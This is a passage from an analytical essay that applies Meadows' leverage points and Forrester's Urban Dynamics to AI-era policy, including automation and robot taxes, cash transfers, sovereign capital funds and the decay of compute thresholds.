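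Schoenenberger and Tanase (2017), in *Controlling complex policy problems*, applied network analysis to Forrester's World Dynamics, a classic model of the world's population, economy and environment. They calculated which variables someone would have to control to steer the model into any chosen state, and found that 53 percent of them were enough. Variables that ranked high in this analysis affected the model's behavior significantly more than low-ranked ones, which is good evidence that some places in a model matter more than others. But the analysis ranks the variables of only one model, and controlling half the variables in the world economy would be a large change for a government to make. Governments usually have narrower aims, which might require controlling fewer variables.

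Many analysts look for leverage points in a diagram whose arrows connect causes to effects, without ever building a simulation. *Screening potential leverage points in complex systems using an analytical framework* describes current practice as a mixture of storytelling, rules of thumb and opaque software, and proposes scoring each variable by its connections. Such scores can narrow a long list of candidates, but a diagram that omits the strength of each link can't be used to determine which of two opposing feedback loops will dominate.

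Someone has to decide what goes into a model before any of these methods can find leverage in it. *Places to intervene in a model*, a 2026 system dynamics conference paper, uses Meadows' twelve levels to classify the changes that modelers make in response to suggestions from the people they work with. The changes moved from deep to shallow during a project. Early decisions limited what later versions could do, and even careful work on numbers and feedback loops was shallow compared with those decisions. The paper supports the idea that deep choices constrain shallow ones, but only for models, where the modelers choose the structure before filling in the numbers. It also suggests a reason to be careful with model-based rankings, since no analysis of a model of AI adoption will find leverage in elections if the model leaves out voters.

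### Whether people neglect the deep levels

Abson and colleagues argued in 2017 that many sustainability measures target places that are tangible and easy to change but have little power to transform a system. Several of them then worked on the Dorninger review, which examined whether published research shows this pattern.

In October 2017, Dorninger and colleagues searched two large databases for English-language empirical studies on sustainability and change in food or energy systems, and found 1,906 papers published since 1990. They kept only those that described a specific intervention or proposed one based on observations. They had 433 papers left after reading the abstracts and 301 after reading the full texts, of which 129 were about food and 172 about energy. The team recorded 16 features of each paper, including its methods, the level of the intervention and who was supposed to carry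 it out. They first tested the coding on 12 papers, and they checked one another's decisions.

Intent was rare in the review's totals, but design was nearly as common as parameters, so it is hard to say design was neglected. Information flows made up the largest part of design because many papers recommended producing or sharing more knowledge. Dorninger and colleagues see this as a natural bias among scientists. The shortage they found is therefore mainly in work on rules, goals and paradigms.

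Researchers in different fields also studied different leverage points. The 52 engineering papers mostly dealt with parameters, while 88 papers with a social and political approach concentrated on design and intent and rarely dealt with parameters. For about 80 percent of the interventions, researchers did not claim that the system would be transformed. When they did expect a transformation, they most often expected it from new technology (27 percent), and less often from new laws and policies (15 percent).

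The review did not measure how governments, companies or campaigners divide their efforts, and some of them, such as advertisers and political parties, spend heavily on changing what people want. The search may also have missed some work on paradigms, since a study of how a society's assumptions change may contain no specific intervention. Even if people neglect the deep levels, this is a mistake only if working at those levels would achieve more, which nobody has measured.

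### Knowing which way to push

Meadows's 1999 essay repeated Forrester's warning that people often know where a leverage point is but push it in the wrong direction. Forrester had concluded that economic growth was a leverage point for many of the world's problems and governments were wrong to keep pushing for more of it. His model of a city led to a similarly unwelcome conclusion about subsidized housing.

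The ranking does not show which direction to push a system in. If deeper changes do have larger effects, a push in the wrong direction also does more damage at a deeper level. For example, a government that makes leadership in AI its overriding national goal has intervened at level 3, but it may also have strengthened the loops through which people lose influence.

A simulation can suggest which way to adjust a leverage point, but the answer may not apply to other systems. In the hiring model, shortening the delay in adjustment steadies the workforce. In a model of a car dealer's inventory that Meadows described in her 2008 book, shortening the delay in reacting made the swings worse, and lengthening it calmed them. Someone who knew only that delays were at level 9 couldn't tell which case they were facing.

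Jenal, in *Stop Using Leverage Points*, objects to the metaphor itself. A lever simply moves an object when someone pushes it, whereas people and institutions respond to being pushed. Jenal draws on the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who argued that people pursuing a purpose notice only "arcs of circuits" and miss the loops those arcs belong to. They try to change one thing without understanding the network of balancing loops that keeps it where it is.

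Jenal describes an international development agency in an African country that had a university draw detailed diagrams, full of feedback loops, of several systems and identify the most influential variables. Staff then turned these into projects by cutting pieces out of the diagrams and redrawing each as a straight chain of causes and effects, starting from the leverage point. Jenal thinks this step defeated the purpose of the exercise.

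Planners could easily make the same mistake with a tax on AI. They might trace its effects to lower profits and then to slower investment, and stop there. They would miss the rest of the loop, in which lower profits give companies a reason to lobby against the tax, and the companies may get it repealed.

One agency's practice can't establish how common the problem is. The example also shows people discarding information they already had. They could avoid this by tracing each effect back to the people who would respond to it. Jenal's criticism is strongest against anyone who expects to control a society by finding the right place to push. It applies less to Meadows, who ended her essay by suggesting that power has more to do with letting go than pushing leverage points. Jenal quotes that passage with approval and still considers Meadows's twelve ideas useful for understanding systems, but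 would not call them leverage points.

### Who can push, and where to start

Meadows' ranking does not take into account who can make a change. Dorninger and colleagues recorded who was supposed to act. The papers they reviewed named policymakers in 44 percent of cases, and local communities, cooperatives and farmers in 24 percent. Dorninger and colleagues left the question of who should intervene to later research.

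In southwestern Ethiopia, national farm policy has been eroding local customs of sharing labor. Riechers and colleagues recount that when researchers asked local people where they would intervene, most identified ways to weaken the dominant institutions and goals, but many felt they had no power to act on these ideas. Seeing the deep leverage points was of little use to them without allies in government.

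Defenders of the list often answer its critics by claiming less for it. Fischer and Riechers (2019), in *A leverage points perspective on sustainability*, call their approach a "heuristic and practical tool". On this view, the levels work as a checklist. Someone planning an AI policy could ask which numbers it changes, who would learn something new, who writes the rules and what the institutions involved are trying to achieve. This is a good use of the list, and it doesn't require the ranking to be correct. But if the list is only a checklist, it isn't evidence that a campaign to change a paradigm will have more effect than a tax.

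Defenders also reply that changes at different levels work together. Riechers and colleagues use the term "chain of leverage" for elements at several depths, and at several levels of government, that strengthen one another. They recommend four steps:

1. Identify the system's important parameters, feedbacks, design features and goals.
2. Work out which of these are dominant, which have been pushed aside and which conflict.
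3. Look for links that join them into chains.
4. Find places to strengthen a desirable chain or weaken a harmful one, for instance by supplying a missing element.

For Ethiopia, Riechers and colleagues suggest bringing customs of sharing labor and knowledge into national policy while weakening institutions that focus on output. The first step need not be at a deep leverage point, because changing a number can lead people to question a goal. This brings the idea of leverage points closer to the view of people who favor small steps.

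Chains of leverage describe real policies better than a list of separate levels does, but there is still little evidence for them. Riechers and colleagues judged the strength of each element in Ethiopia from their long experience of the region and did not test an intervention. The idea is also flexible enough to explain almost any result afterwards. Its proponents can say that a small change started a chain if it succeeds, or that deeper levels overpowered it if it fails. To make a chain testable, they would have to name the links in advance. For example, they could predict that paying households a dividend from a tax on AI will create a group of voters who defend the tax, then check whether those voters turn out when a government tries to repeal it.

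## Forrester and policies that backfire

Before Jay Forrester modeled cities, he studied companies whose own policies were hurting them. *The Prophet of Unintended Consequences*, a profile of Forrester in strategy+business, describes a maker of electronic components that kept losing customers. To protect itself against downturns, the company hired more workers only after it had a large backlog of orders. Deliveries were slow, so customers went elsewhere, and the fall in orders made managers even more reluctant to hire. The remedy was to keep a steady workforce and enough inventory to deliver on time.

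Forrester drew a general lesson from such cases in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971), a paper based on his testimony to the US Congress. He argued that people usually know what they want, what pressures they face in their immediate surroundings and how they respond, but can't work out in their heads what will happen when many such responses affect one another for years. They learned about cause and effect from simple things like a hot stove, which burns them immediately and where they touch it. In a company or a city, the cause of a problem may lie years back and in another department, while something more recent and nearby looks like the cause.

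According to Forrester, people tend to push where they can change very little, or to push real leverage points in the wrong direction. Early results can hide the mistake, because many policies help for a few years and do harm later.

Forrester's main evidence came from computer models he built from managers' descriptions of their own policies. Many of these models reproduced the company's troubles, so sensible people can cause their own problems without noticing. But he gave no figures for how often they push leverage points the wrong way. A model can also be wrong about which way to push. In his model of the world, halving the normal birth rate made the population fall at first, but better living conditions then pushed it up again. In most countries since then, birth rates have kept falling as living conditions improved.

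### A city with a fixed amount of land

Forrester began studying cities in 1968, when John Collins, a former mayor of Boston, took the office next to his at MIT. They spent weeks questioning people who knew cities from experience, and Forrester published the resulting model in his 1969 book *Urban Dynamics*.

The Harvard Crimson's *An Answer From the Computer* (1971) lists the model's nine main stocks. Three are businesses (new, mature and declining), three are housing (premium, worker and low-income), and three are groups of people (managers and professionals, skilled workers, and the "underemployed"). "Underemployed" is Forrester's term for the poorest group, who have unskilled work or none. Premium housing becomes worker housing after about 30 years, then low-income housing after about 50 more. Businesses employ fewer people as they age.

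The simulated city grows for about 100 years, until buildings cover all its land. New construction then slows, and the existing buildings age. Old houses hold more people than new ones, while old businesses provide fewer jobs, so the city ends up with plenty of cheap housing and too little work for its residents.

The city's attractiveness, which combines everything that makes a group of people move in or out, links it to the rest of the country. Suppose that only housing and jobs matter, that the model multiplies a factor for each, and that arrivals equal departures when the product is 1. A housing program raises the housing factor to 1.2, so more people arrive than leave. They fill the homes and compete for work until the housing factor falls to 1.1 and the job factor to 0.91, which brings the product back to about 1. Housing is still somewhat better than before the program, but jobs are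 harder to find.

Forrester let the city stagnate until year 250 and then ran each policy for 50 years. The Harvard Crimson reported the results of four programs that were popular at the time. The result for slum clearance comes from *Low Income Housing in the Context of Jay Forrester's Urban Dynamics* (Jarzynka, 2006), a master's essay that reran the model.

| Policy | What the run assumes | Result in the model |
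|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Public works jobs, or transport to jobs outside the city | More people move up into skilled work, but many more underemployed people arrive, taxes rise and fewer businesses open |
| Training | Free and always successful; reaches 5 percent of the underemployed each year | Slightly more upward mobility and new business; new arrivals absorb almost all the gains |
| Financial aid | Outside money for services such as schools and health care, with no cut in local taxes | Underemployed population up 8 percent; underemployed people per available job up 9 percent; local taxes rise |
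| Low-cost housing | Outside money to house 5 percent of the underemployed each year; shortages of land and labor hold this to 2.5 percent | Fewer new businesses, higher taxes and less upward mobility |
| Slum clearance | Demolition of 5 percent of low-income housing each year | Fewer underemployed people, more skilled workers and lower unemployment among the poorest, but more crowding |

The training result is the most surprising, since the program costs the city nothing and never fails. Forrester recommended demolishing some of the worst housing every year and encouraging industry to use the land. He wanted the resulting housing shortage to last, because it would stop new arrivals from overwhelming the recovery.

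### How subsidized housing makes the simulated city worse

Money from outside pays for the housing program, so the cost of building has nothing to do with its failure. The damage happens in these steps:

1. The program builds homes, and the construction work provides some jobs.
2. More underemployed people move in because homes are easier to find. The model also multiplies arrivals by up to three simply because a housing program exists.
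3. The new homes take up land that new businesses could have used.
4. The growing low-income population needs more public spending per person, so taxes rise and discourage businesses further.
5. Skilled workers leave. The model assumes that they avoid cities with many poor residents, so a city with one skilled worker for each underemployed person is only 80 percent as attractive to them as a city with two.
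6. Existing businesses age and shed jobs, few new ones replace them, and fewer underemployed people can move up. People keep arriving until work is so scarce that the city is no more attractive than anywhere else.

Forrester thought that in real cities the decline would become a reinforcing loop, because people would demand still more low-cost housing as a district became poorer.

### Criticisms and replies

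The US Department of Housing and Urban Development paid $210,000 for a two-year effort to validate the model and appointed some of the model's harshest critics to the advisory committee. Alfeld, who directed MIT's urban program at the time, recalls in *Urban dynamics* (1995) that the committee wanted published data or research behind every relationship in the model. Forrester had relied mostly on the judgment of people with experience of cities, so the committee rejected nearly everything. He replied in 1973 that its members were applying standards from other kinds of modeling.

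Forrester defended his numbers in *Social Systems Analysis* (1970), a report for the Science Council of Canada. Each number stood for something practitioners could recognize and argue about, and he thought exact values mattered much less than which things affected which. Stonebraker's *A Simplification of Forrester's Model of an Urban Area* (1972) gave this some support. A version with 81 equations instead of 150 produced comparable results for all 11 of Forrester's programs, so the results don't depend on fine detail.

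Other researchers who experimented with the model were less satisfied. Gray, Pessel and Varaiya reran it with different key numbers and criticized its economics in *A Critique of Forrester's Model of an Urban Area* (1972). In *Assumptions In Forrester's Urban Dynamics Model And Their Implications* (1972), Babcock found a bias in the model's starting assumptions and showed that it reached a different equilibrium when adjusted to fit urban data.

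Forrester's defense of his numbers also doesn't address what the model leaves out. *Forrester's Urban Dynamics* (Jaeckel, 1972), a sociologist's critique, examined whether a closed system could adequately represent a city. The model has no suburbs that compete for businesses or send in commuters. The rest of the country is an unlimited source of people, and nothing that happens in the city changes conditions there. If a training program helps someone get a better job in another city, the move appears in the model only as the loss of a skilled worker.

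A policy could therefore appear to succeed, and the city look healthier, because poor people had gone elsewhere or had never managed to move in. In an *Erratum* to their 1971 paper on the model, Averch and Levine restated their objection that each city would pursue "a laissez-faire policy designed to benefit 'productive' economic forces".

Forrester had a partial answer. He claimed that a revived city would take in more low-income people each year than a stagnant one, because more of them would move up into skilled work and make room for others. He also acknowledged in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems (Part II)* that what is good for a city can conflict with what is good for the country, and he held that urban programs succeed only if they raise the average quality of life nationally. But his model can't measure that average, since it contains only one city.

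Leaving out the outside world matters most for national policy, the subject of his testimony. If one city builds cheap housing, it becomes more attractive than its neighbors. As Jarzynka points out, if federal money pays for such housing everywhere, no city gains much of an advantage, and people have little reason to move. The second step in the decline then mostly disappears. The new homes would still take up land, but that alone might do much less damage.

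### Later tests

Jarzynka supports public housing and admitted to being biased against Forrester's conclusion. The essay's main changes to the model were to move uninhabitable buildings, which Forrester had counted as available housing, into a separate stock and to remove the extra arrivals he attributed to the mere existence of a program. Building low-cost housing still raised unemployment among the poorest residents and made it harder for them to move up. Employment trends were still adverse when the program housed only 1 percent of these residents a year. But slum clearance, Forrester's remedy, now did almost nothing, though it had worked well in the original model.

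Jarzynka also compared the age and value of housing in about 280 metropolitan areas. If housing loses value as it ages, homes should be more expensive in areas where they are newer. The correlation was 0.01 in 1990 and 0.13 in 2000, so age explained less than 2 percent of the variation in either year. When some old homes could become premium housing in the model, however, the simulated city behaved much as before.

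Detroit was a harder case because it had built little public housing, cleared slums, zoned land for industry and had a skilled workforce, yet businesses didn't come. By the 1990s it had about 60,000 empty lots. Jarzynka could reproduce this pattern only by assuming, as a rough stand-in for racism, that skilled workers and managers avoided poor residents much more strongly than Forrester had supposed.

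All these runs assume, as Forrester did, a single city and an unlimited outside population, so they can't test the objection about migration. Jarzynka cites more direct evidence from 1970s studies of who moved into vacated homes, which found that the cheapest homes were more likely to go to people who already lived in the city than to newcomers. Subsidized housing also had long waiting lists, which would discourage people from moving to a city to get it.

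Alfeld and colleagues tried the ideas in real towns. In Lowell, Massachusetts, where unemployment was stuck at 12 percent, the school board turned down a cheap factory building that it had been using for classes, because the town needed jobs more. Six months later a company bought the building and moved 1,000 jobs there. Alfeld was sure the model had helped, but conceded that nobody could separate its influence from everything else happening in Lowell.

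In Concord, a wealthy town near Boston, residents used simple versions of the model to work out how to stop growth, and chose to restrict housing. The population rose only from 15,000 to 16,500 between 1970 and 1990, while the price of a three-bedroom house went from $42,500 to more than $300,000. Consumer prices roughly tripled, so the real price of the house about doubled. This fits Forrester's idea that a housing shortage keeps people out. It also shows what worried his critics, since Alfeld remarks that only the newcomers paid for it.

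Meadows concluded that Forrester was right and pointed out that cities had since torn down many housing projects. The demolitions are weak evidence for his explanation. Many projects were badly maintained and isolated poor families in large towers, which could have ruined them even if they had attracted nobody from elsewhere. Cities also replaced many of them with mixed-income housing and rent vouchers, not industry. Forrester was probably right that planners overlook how a program changes who moves to a city. His larger claim, that poor people would be better off with less subsidized housing, remains unproven because neither the model nor the later tests tracked the people who left or never got in.

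### What counts as policy resistance

Forrester's housing program is an example of policy resistance, the tendency of a system's own feedback to cancel or reverse a policy's intended effect. The same thing happens to people on a diet. They eat less and lose weight, but the weight loss makes them hungrier, so they eat more again.

Policies can disappoint for other reasons too. Suppose a city builds a highway to shorten commutes:

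- If the highway is too small for the traffic that already exists, the policy has simply failed.
- If the city reserves a lane for shared cars and drivers put dummies in the passenger seat, they are evading the rule.
- If commutes get shorter but the noise keeps nearby residents awake, the highway has worked and has a side effect.
- If shorter commutes persuade more people to drive until the trip takes as long as before, that is policy resistance.

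The improvement itself causes the response that undoes it only in the last case. To show policy resistance, one therefore has to trace that loop, not just point to a disappointing result. The distinction matters because a bigger highway might fix an ordinary failure but would attract even more traffic in the last case.

A policy can bring some benefit even when policy resistance is complete. If the highway fills up until commutes are as long as before, more people are still making trips they wanted to make. Similarly, a housing program that leaves a city no more attractive may have housed thousands of people.

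### Redistributing the income from AI

Kulveit and colleagues describe a policy that could backfire in this way. If AI replaces most paid work, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then live on money from the state instead of supporting it with their taxes, so the government would have less reason to listen to them. In the paper's terms, redistribution shifts the burden, because it repairs people's economic position by making them depend more on a state that may itself be drifting away from what they want.

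Whether this is policy resistance depends on the aim. If the aim is only to give people an income, a loss of political influence is a side effect. It becomes policy resistance if the government later uses its greater freedom to cut the payments. If the aim is to preserve human influence as a whole, the political loss works directly against it, and redistribution would backfire only if four things were true:

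1. Governments look after citizens partly because they need taxes on citizens' work, and not only because citizens can vote them out.
2. The payments themselves weaken citizens, beyond what automation would have done anyway.
3. Officials can cut the payments or attach conditions to them without losing power.
4. Citizens lose more political influence by depending on the state than they gain by having money.

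The argument seems weakest on the second condition. Automation would end most tax revenue from wages whether or not the government redistributed anything. The fair comparison is therefore between people who live on state payments and people who have lost their wages and get nothing. Those who get nothing pay no more in tax, and have less money to spend on lawyers, campaigns or independent media. Redistribution does add one danger, because whoever controls the payments can threaten to stop them.

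The third condition doesn't hold everywhere today. Retired people in many democracies depend heavily on state pensions, and politicians are afraid to cut them because retirees vote in large numbers. But pensioners can also claim to have earned their benefits through decades of work, and people who had never worked might find it harder to defend theirs.

Resource-rich states offer the closest evidence. Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy. Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) objected that oil-rich countries might differ from others in ways unrelated to oil, so it followed individual countries over much longer periods. It found that greater reliance on resources did not make them more authoritarian. Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change*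 (2014) that foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments took control of the industry in the 1970s, and that the harm to democracy appears after that. If they are right, the harm depends on how much of the money the government controls, and the same question would apply to AI.

Most of these governments spent the money as they saw fit, but Alaska pays some of its oil money directly to residents. Alaskans have received a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982, and they pay no state income tax. After Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend in 2016, it became a central issue in the 2018 election, which Mike Dunleavy won after promising larger payments. In this case, people who received money from the state used their votes to defend it. However, Alaska was already a democracy when the oil money arrived, and few residents could live on the dividend, which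 is usually between $1,000 and $2,000.

Overall, the evidence gives more reason to fear that AI revenue would help autocracies survive than that it would turn established democracies into autocracies. But even rulers with oil money have reason to fear unrest. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion in new spending, presumably to prevent protests at home. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated forces and AI surveillance could remove that fear. Refusing to redistribute would not reduce this danger.

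## Changing numbers: automation taxes, transfers and compute thresholds

Many proposals for preserving human influence would change a number, such as the tax on machines, the size of a payment to citizens, or the amount of computing that triggers safety rules. Meadows put most numbers at the weak end of her list of leverage points, but she placed taxes at several levels depending on what they do. It therefore helps to ask whether each new number would strengthen or weaken a feedback loop, and how large it would have to be to make a difference.

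### Whether taxes encourage automation

If a cashier and a self-checkout machine cost a shop almost the same, taxes can determine which it chooses. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that the United States taxed labor at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 percent. The rate on software and equipment was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the tax reforms of 2017.

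An effective tax rate combines all the taxes and allowances that affect a decision. For workers, it includes payroll tax and income tax. For machines, it includes taxes on companies and their investors, minus the deductions companies take as equipment loses value. A company that can deduct a machine's full price in the first year gets the tax savings sooner than one that must spread the deduction over ten years. More generous deductions account for about half of the fall since 2000. In 2025 Congress made full first-year deductions permanent for most equipment, including the servers that run AI.

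Acemoglu and colleagues worry most about tasks that machines do only slightly more cheaply than people. Automating them adds little to output but still eliminates someone's job. In their model, a 10.15 percent tax on automation would raise employment by 1.14 percent and labor's share of national income by 1.93 percentage points. Companies would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15 percent. For example, a shop that pays a cashier $100 for a task would keep the cashier if a machine could do it for $95, but would still buy the machine if it could do it for $60.

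This limits what such a tax could do about AI. If a person charges $100 for a task and AI does it for $10, the tax would have to be 900 percent to make the costs equal. Because the tax is a percentage of the price, the amount per task also shrinks as AI gets cheaper. A modest automation tax would protect jobs where AI is only slightly cheaper than people, and it would protect fewer of them each year.

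Critics dispute that the tax system has a bias. *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* argues that the answer depends on the benchmark. US law is too generous to capital compared with an ideal income tax, which would treat returns on investment like wages, but too harsh compared with an ideal consumption tax, which would not tax those returns. The essay adds that robots are the product of engineers' labor, and that engineers often pay higher tax rates than the workers their machines might replace. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes on investment, objects that cashiers no longer needed at the checkout can do other productive work. This reply holds as long as such work exists for them, which the gradual disempowerment argument calls into question.

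Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, which compared US counties that benefited a lot from faster tax deductions for investment with counties that benefited less. Investment rose 3.3 percent more in the first group and employment rose 2 percent more, with no difference in wages. Some of those jobs may have come from other counties, and much equipment doesn't replace workers. But the result makes it hard to argue that cheaper capital always reduces employment.

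One reform that Acemoglu and colleagues recommend combines a 12.9 percent automation tax with a slightly lower tax on capital in general, so that companies use more machines for tasks machines already do well and replace fewer people elsewhere. To collect such a tax, officials would have to distinguish machines that replace workers from machines that help them. This is difficult for factory equipment and may be impossible for AI, because the same subscription can assist an accountant at first and replace them months later.

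Employment and labor's share of income don't always respond to the same measures. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that their best mix of ordinary taxes would raise employment by 4.02 percent but labor's share by only 0.78 percentage points, while their automation tax would raise labor's share more and employment less. In *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, Tritsaris (2025) similarly found in growth simulations that wages and labor's share respond to largely separate policies. A government that wants to preserve people's bargaining power would have to decide whether to target employment, wages or labor's share. Higher wages alone could be a misleading sign of bargaining power if companies need fewer people every year.

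### How high economists would set a robot tax

Economists who have calculated the best tax on robots mostly find that it is low. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, modeled an economy where robots replace workers in routine jobs and make other workers more productive. In their model, the best tax was 7 percent in the first decade, 3 percent in the second, 1 percent in the third and zero after that.

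The robot tax is useful at first because the government can see what people earn but not what kind of work they do. If it gives generous support to everyone with a low income, some highly paid people will work less to qualify. The tax raises the wages of routine workers relative to others, which weakens that incentive and allows more generous support. It then falls to zero because older routine workers retire, while young people can choose another occupation. If AI can also do the non-routine jobs, young people no longer have that choice, so the reason for phasing out the tax disappears and much of the model no longer applies.

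Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, relied less on assumptions about how production works. They used estimates of how robots had changed wages at different income levels to calculate the tax those changes would justify. Their April 2022 draft gave a range of 3.78 to 6.42 percent. MIT News' *Should we tax robots?* reports the published range as 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value. They also found that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, because each additional robot has less effect on inequality.

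The wage estimates came from data on industrial robots in the United States between 1990 and 2007, when each robot added in manufacturing replaced about 3.3 workers. Software that can do parts of almost any office job might affect wages quite differently.

A bigger limitation, for the question of human influence, is that these economists looked for the tax that gave the best balance of consumption, leisure and income inequality. Their models leave out the possibility that people lose their say in government because companies and the state no longer need their work. The results are good evidence that a high robot tax is an inefficient way to reduce inequality, but they don't show whether one would be worth its economic cost as a way of preserving influence. No one seems to have calculated what rate would be justified for that purpose.

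### Taxes when few people work

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider a more extreme economy in which machines can do nearly all valuable work. As capital's share of income approaches 100 percent, the most a government can raise by taxing labor approaches zero. They recommend taxing consumption instead, since people would still buy things.

Several proposals under discussion in 2026 fit this plan. One is a token tax, a charge on the small units of text or other output that AI models generate. Others are taxes on digital services and on robot services such as house cleaning. Korinek and Lockwood would apply these taxes only to final consumers, not businesses. They would leave taxes on robots and computing hardware mainly for a later stage, because taxing the equipment businesses use for production discourages investment and leaves less to share.

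The exemption makes sense for raising money, but a company that replaced its bookkeepers with AI would owe nothing extra on the tokens it used. The loop in which automation shifts income from workers to AI companies would continue as before. With the exemption, a token tax is close to an ordinary sales tax, at level 12 of Meadows' list. Without it, the tax would make replacing workers more expensive. Economists want to avoid that inefficiency, but it might reduce the gain of the loop, which is a level 7 change. The tax would also raise the cost of AI that helps workers.

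Korinek and Lockwood discuss another reason to tax machines early. A tax on technology that replaces workers could encourage companies to develop tools that make workers more productive. The tax stops having this effect once labor has lost most of its value, so a government would need to introduce it before mass unemployment.

In the model's later stage, autonomous AI systems own capital and use a growing share of the economy's resources for their own purposes. For the government, taxing this capital is then like harvesting a forest, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In the simplest version of the model, the best yearly tax on the capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. If people are less willing to postpone consumption and the capital can grow by 20 percent a year, the best tax rate is about 11 percent.

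We can calculate from these rates how large a tax would have to be to matter. Each year the capital grows by a fifth, and then the government takes its share.

| Tax on AI-owned capital | Growth after tax | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 percent a year | 3.8 years |
| 4 percent | About 15 percent a year | 4.9 years |
| 11 percent | About 7 percent a year | About 10 years |
| 16.7 percent | None | Never |

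A 4 percent tax could pay for a great deal of human consumption while hardly slowing the reinforcing loop. A tax of one sixth stops the growth, and any higher rate shrinks the stock. Someone who cared mainly about consumption would choose a rate near the top of the table, but concern about who controls the economy might justify one near the bottom. The calculation assumes that a government can still make AI systems pay, which would require people to have already kept a good deal of influence.

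### Income without influence

In the largest recent American trial of cash payments, the nonprofit OpenResearch gave 1,000 people with low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, from 2020 to 2023. A comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Vivalt and colleagues reported that people who received $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labor force. Their income apart from the payments was about $1,500 a year lower, so most of the $12,000 a year they received added to their total income.

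Broockman and colleagues studied the same trial and found that the payments had little effect on people's political views or on whether they voted. This counts somewhat against the hope that income alone will sustain people's influence. But it is not a close test, because the recipients could still find work, the money came from a nonprofit, and everyone knew it would stop after three years.

Giving $12,000 a year to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion, or around three fifths of what the federal government collected in 2025. The payments would be much easier to afford if AI made the economy several times richer and the government could tax it.

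Even a generous payment preserves only some kinds of influence. People who live on it can still vote and choose what to buy, but they can't strike or threaten to resign.

The Alaska dividend has lasted much longer than the trial. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found no fall in total employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that residents spent the money locally, creating jobs that made up for any loss.

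Alaska also shows that a popular payment can be insecure. Voters defended the dividend in the 2018 election, but every year since 2016 the state has paid less than the old legal formula required. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, including a one-time payment for energy costs, and $1,000 in 2025. Voters kept the dividend but could not control its size, even in a democracy where nearly everyone receives it.

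### Capital funds as buffers

The fund behind the dividend has been safer than the dividend itself. Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the fund, and legislators can spend only the earnings. The fund held roughly $80 billion in 2025 and pays out about 5 percent of its average value a year. Its stock is about twenty times its yearly outflow, which makes it a buffer (level 11). If the oil money stopped, the payments could continue for decades. The constitutional rule that protects this buffer belongs at a much deeper level.

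As wages decline, a fund that owned shares in AI companies could play the same role. Korinek and Lockwood describe it as insurance. If AI stalls, the fund earns little more than usual, but people still have their wages. If AI replaces most work, the shares should become more valuable just as wage taxes bring in much less revenue. The government would need to buy early, though, because the price will rise once investors expect that outcome.

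A fund that pays out 4 percent a year needs $300,000 per person to give each one $12,000 a year. For all American adults, that comes to about $81 trillion, close to half of what American households own. Norway has come near this level per person, with a fund of about $2 trillion for 5.6 million people, but it has had decades of oil revenue. The US government is starting with a much smaller amount, a $1,000 investment account for each child born from 2025 through 2028. If the shares grow by 5 percent a year after inflation, an account will hold about $2,400 when the child turns 18, enough to pay out $96 a year at 4 percent.

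Owning capital could give people a little more influence than receiving a payment, because shares usually carry votes. But at companies such as Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold special shares with ten votes each, so other shareholders can rarely outvote them. If the government votes the fund's shares, the fund adds to the state's power, and citizens gain influence only as far as they control the state.

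Giving shares directly to individuals avoids this, but individuals can sell them. In 1992 Russia began giving every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a few years, partly through later deals with the government, a small group owned much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent that, but it would make the shares less useful to people who need money.

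### Compute thresholds and how they decay

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, used to train an AI model. Regulators like such thresholds because a developer can estimate that number before training starts, whereas nobody can fully test what a model can do until it exists.

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act | Senate Bill 53 |
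| Line | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| What crossing it triggers | The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft | The developer must publish a report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents; if its revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework |
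| How the line can change | The Commission can move it, and can designate individual models below it | The legislature can amend it, with yearly advice from a state agency |

Each threshold is a parameter that determines what a set of rules covers. If it stays fixed while the technology improves, the rules cover less and less of what they were meant to cover.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. A developer who needs 10²⁶ operations to reach some level of capability today would then need the following amount after t years:

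operations needed = 10²⁶ / 6ᵗ

After one year the developer needs about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, and after two years about 2.8 × 10²⁴. The number needed for a model that started at California's threshold would fall below the European threshold, which is ten times lower, in about 15 months.

Progress may be less regular than this. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, likewise combines hardware and better algorithms into a single quantity called effective compute. The paper acknowledges that this measure hides differences between large and small training runs. A technique that makes a very large run six times more efficient might do much less for a small one.

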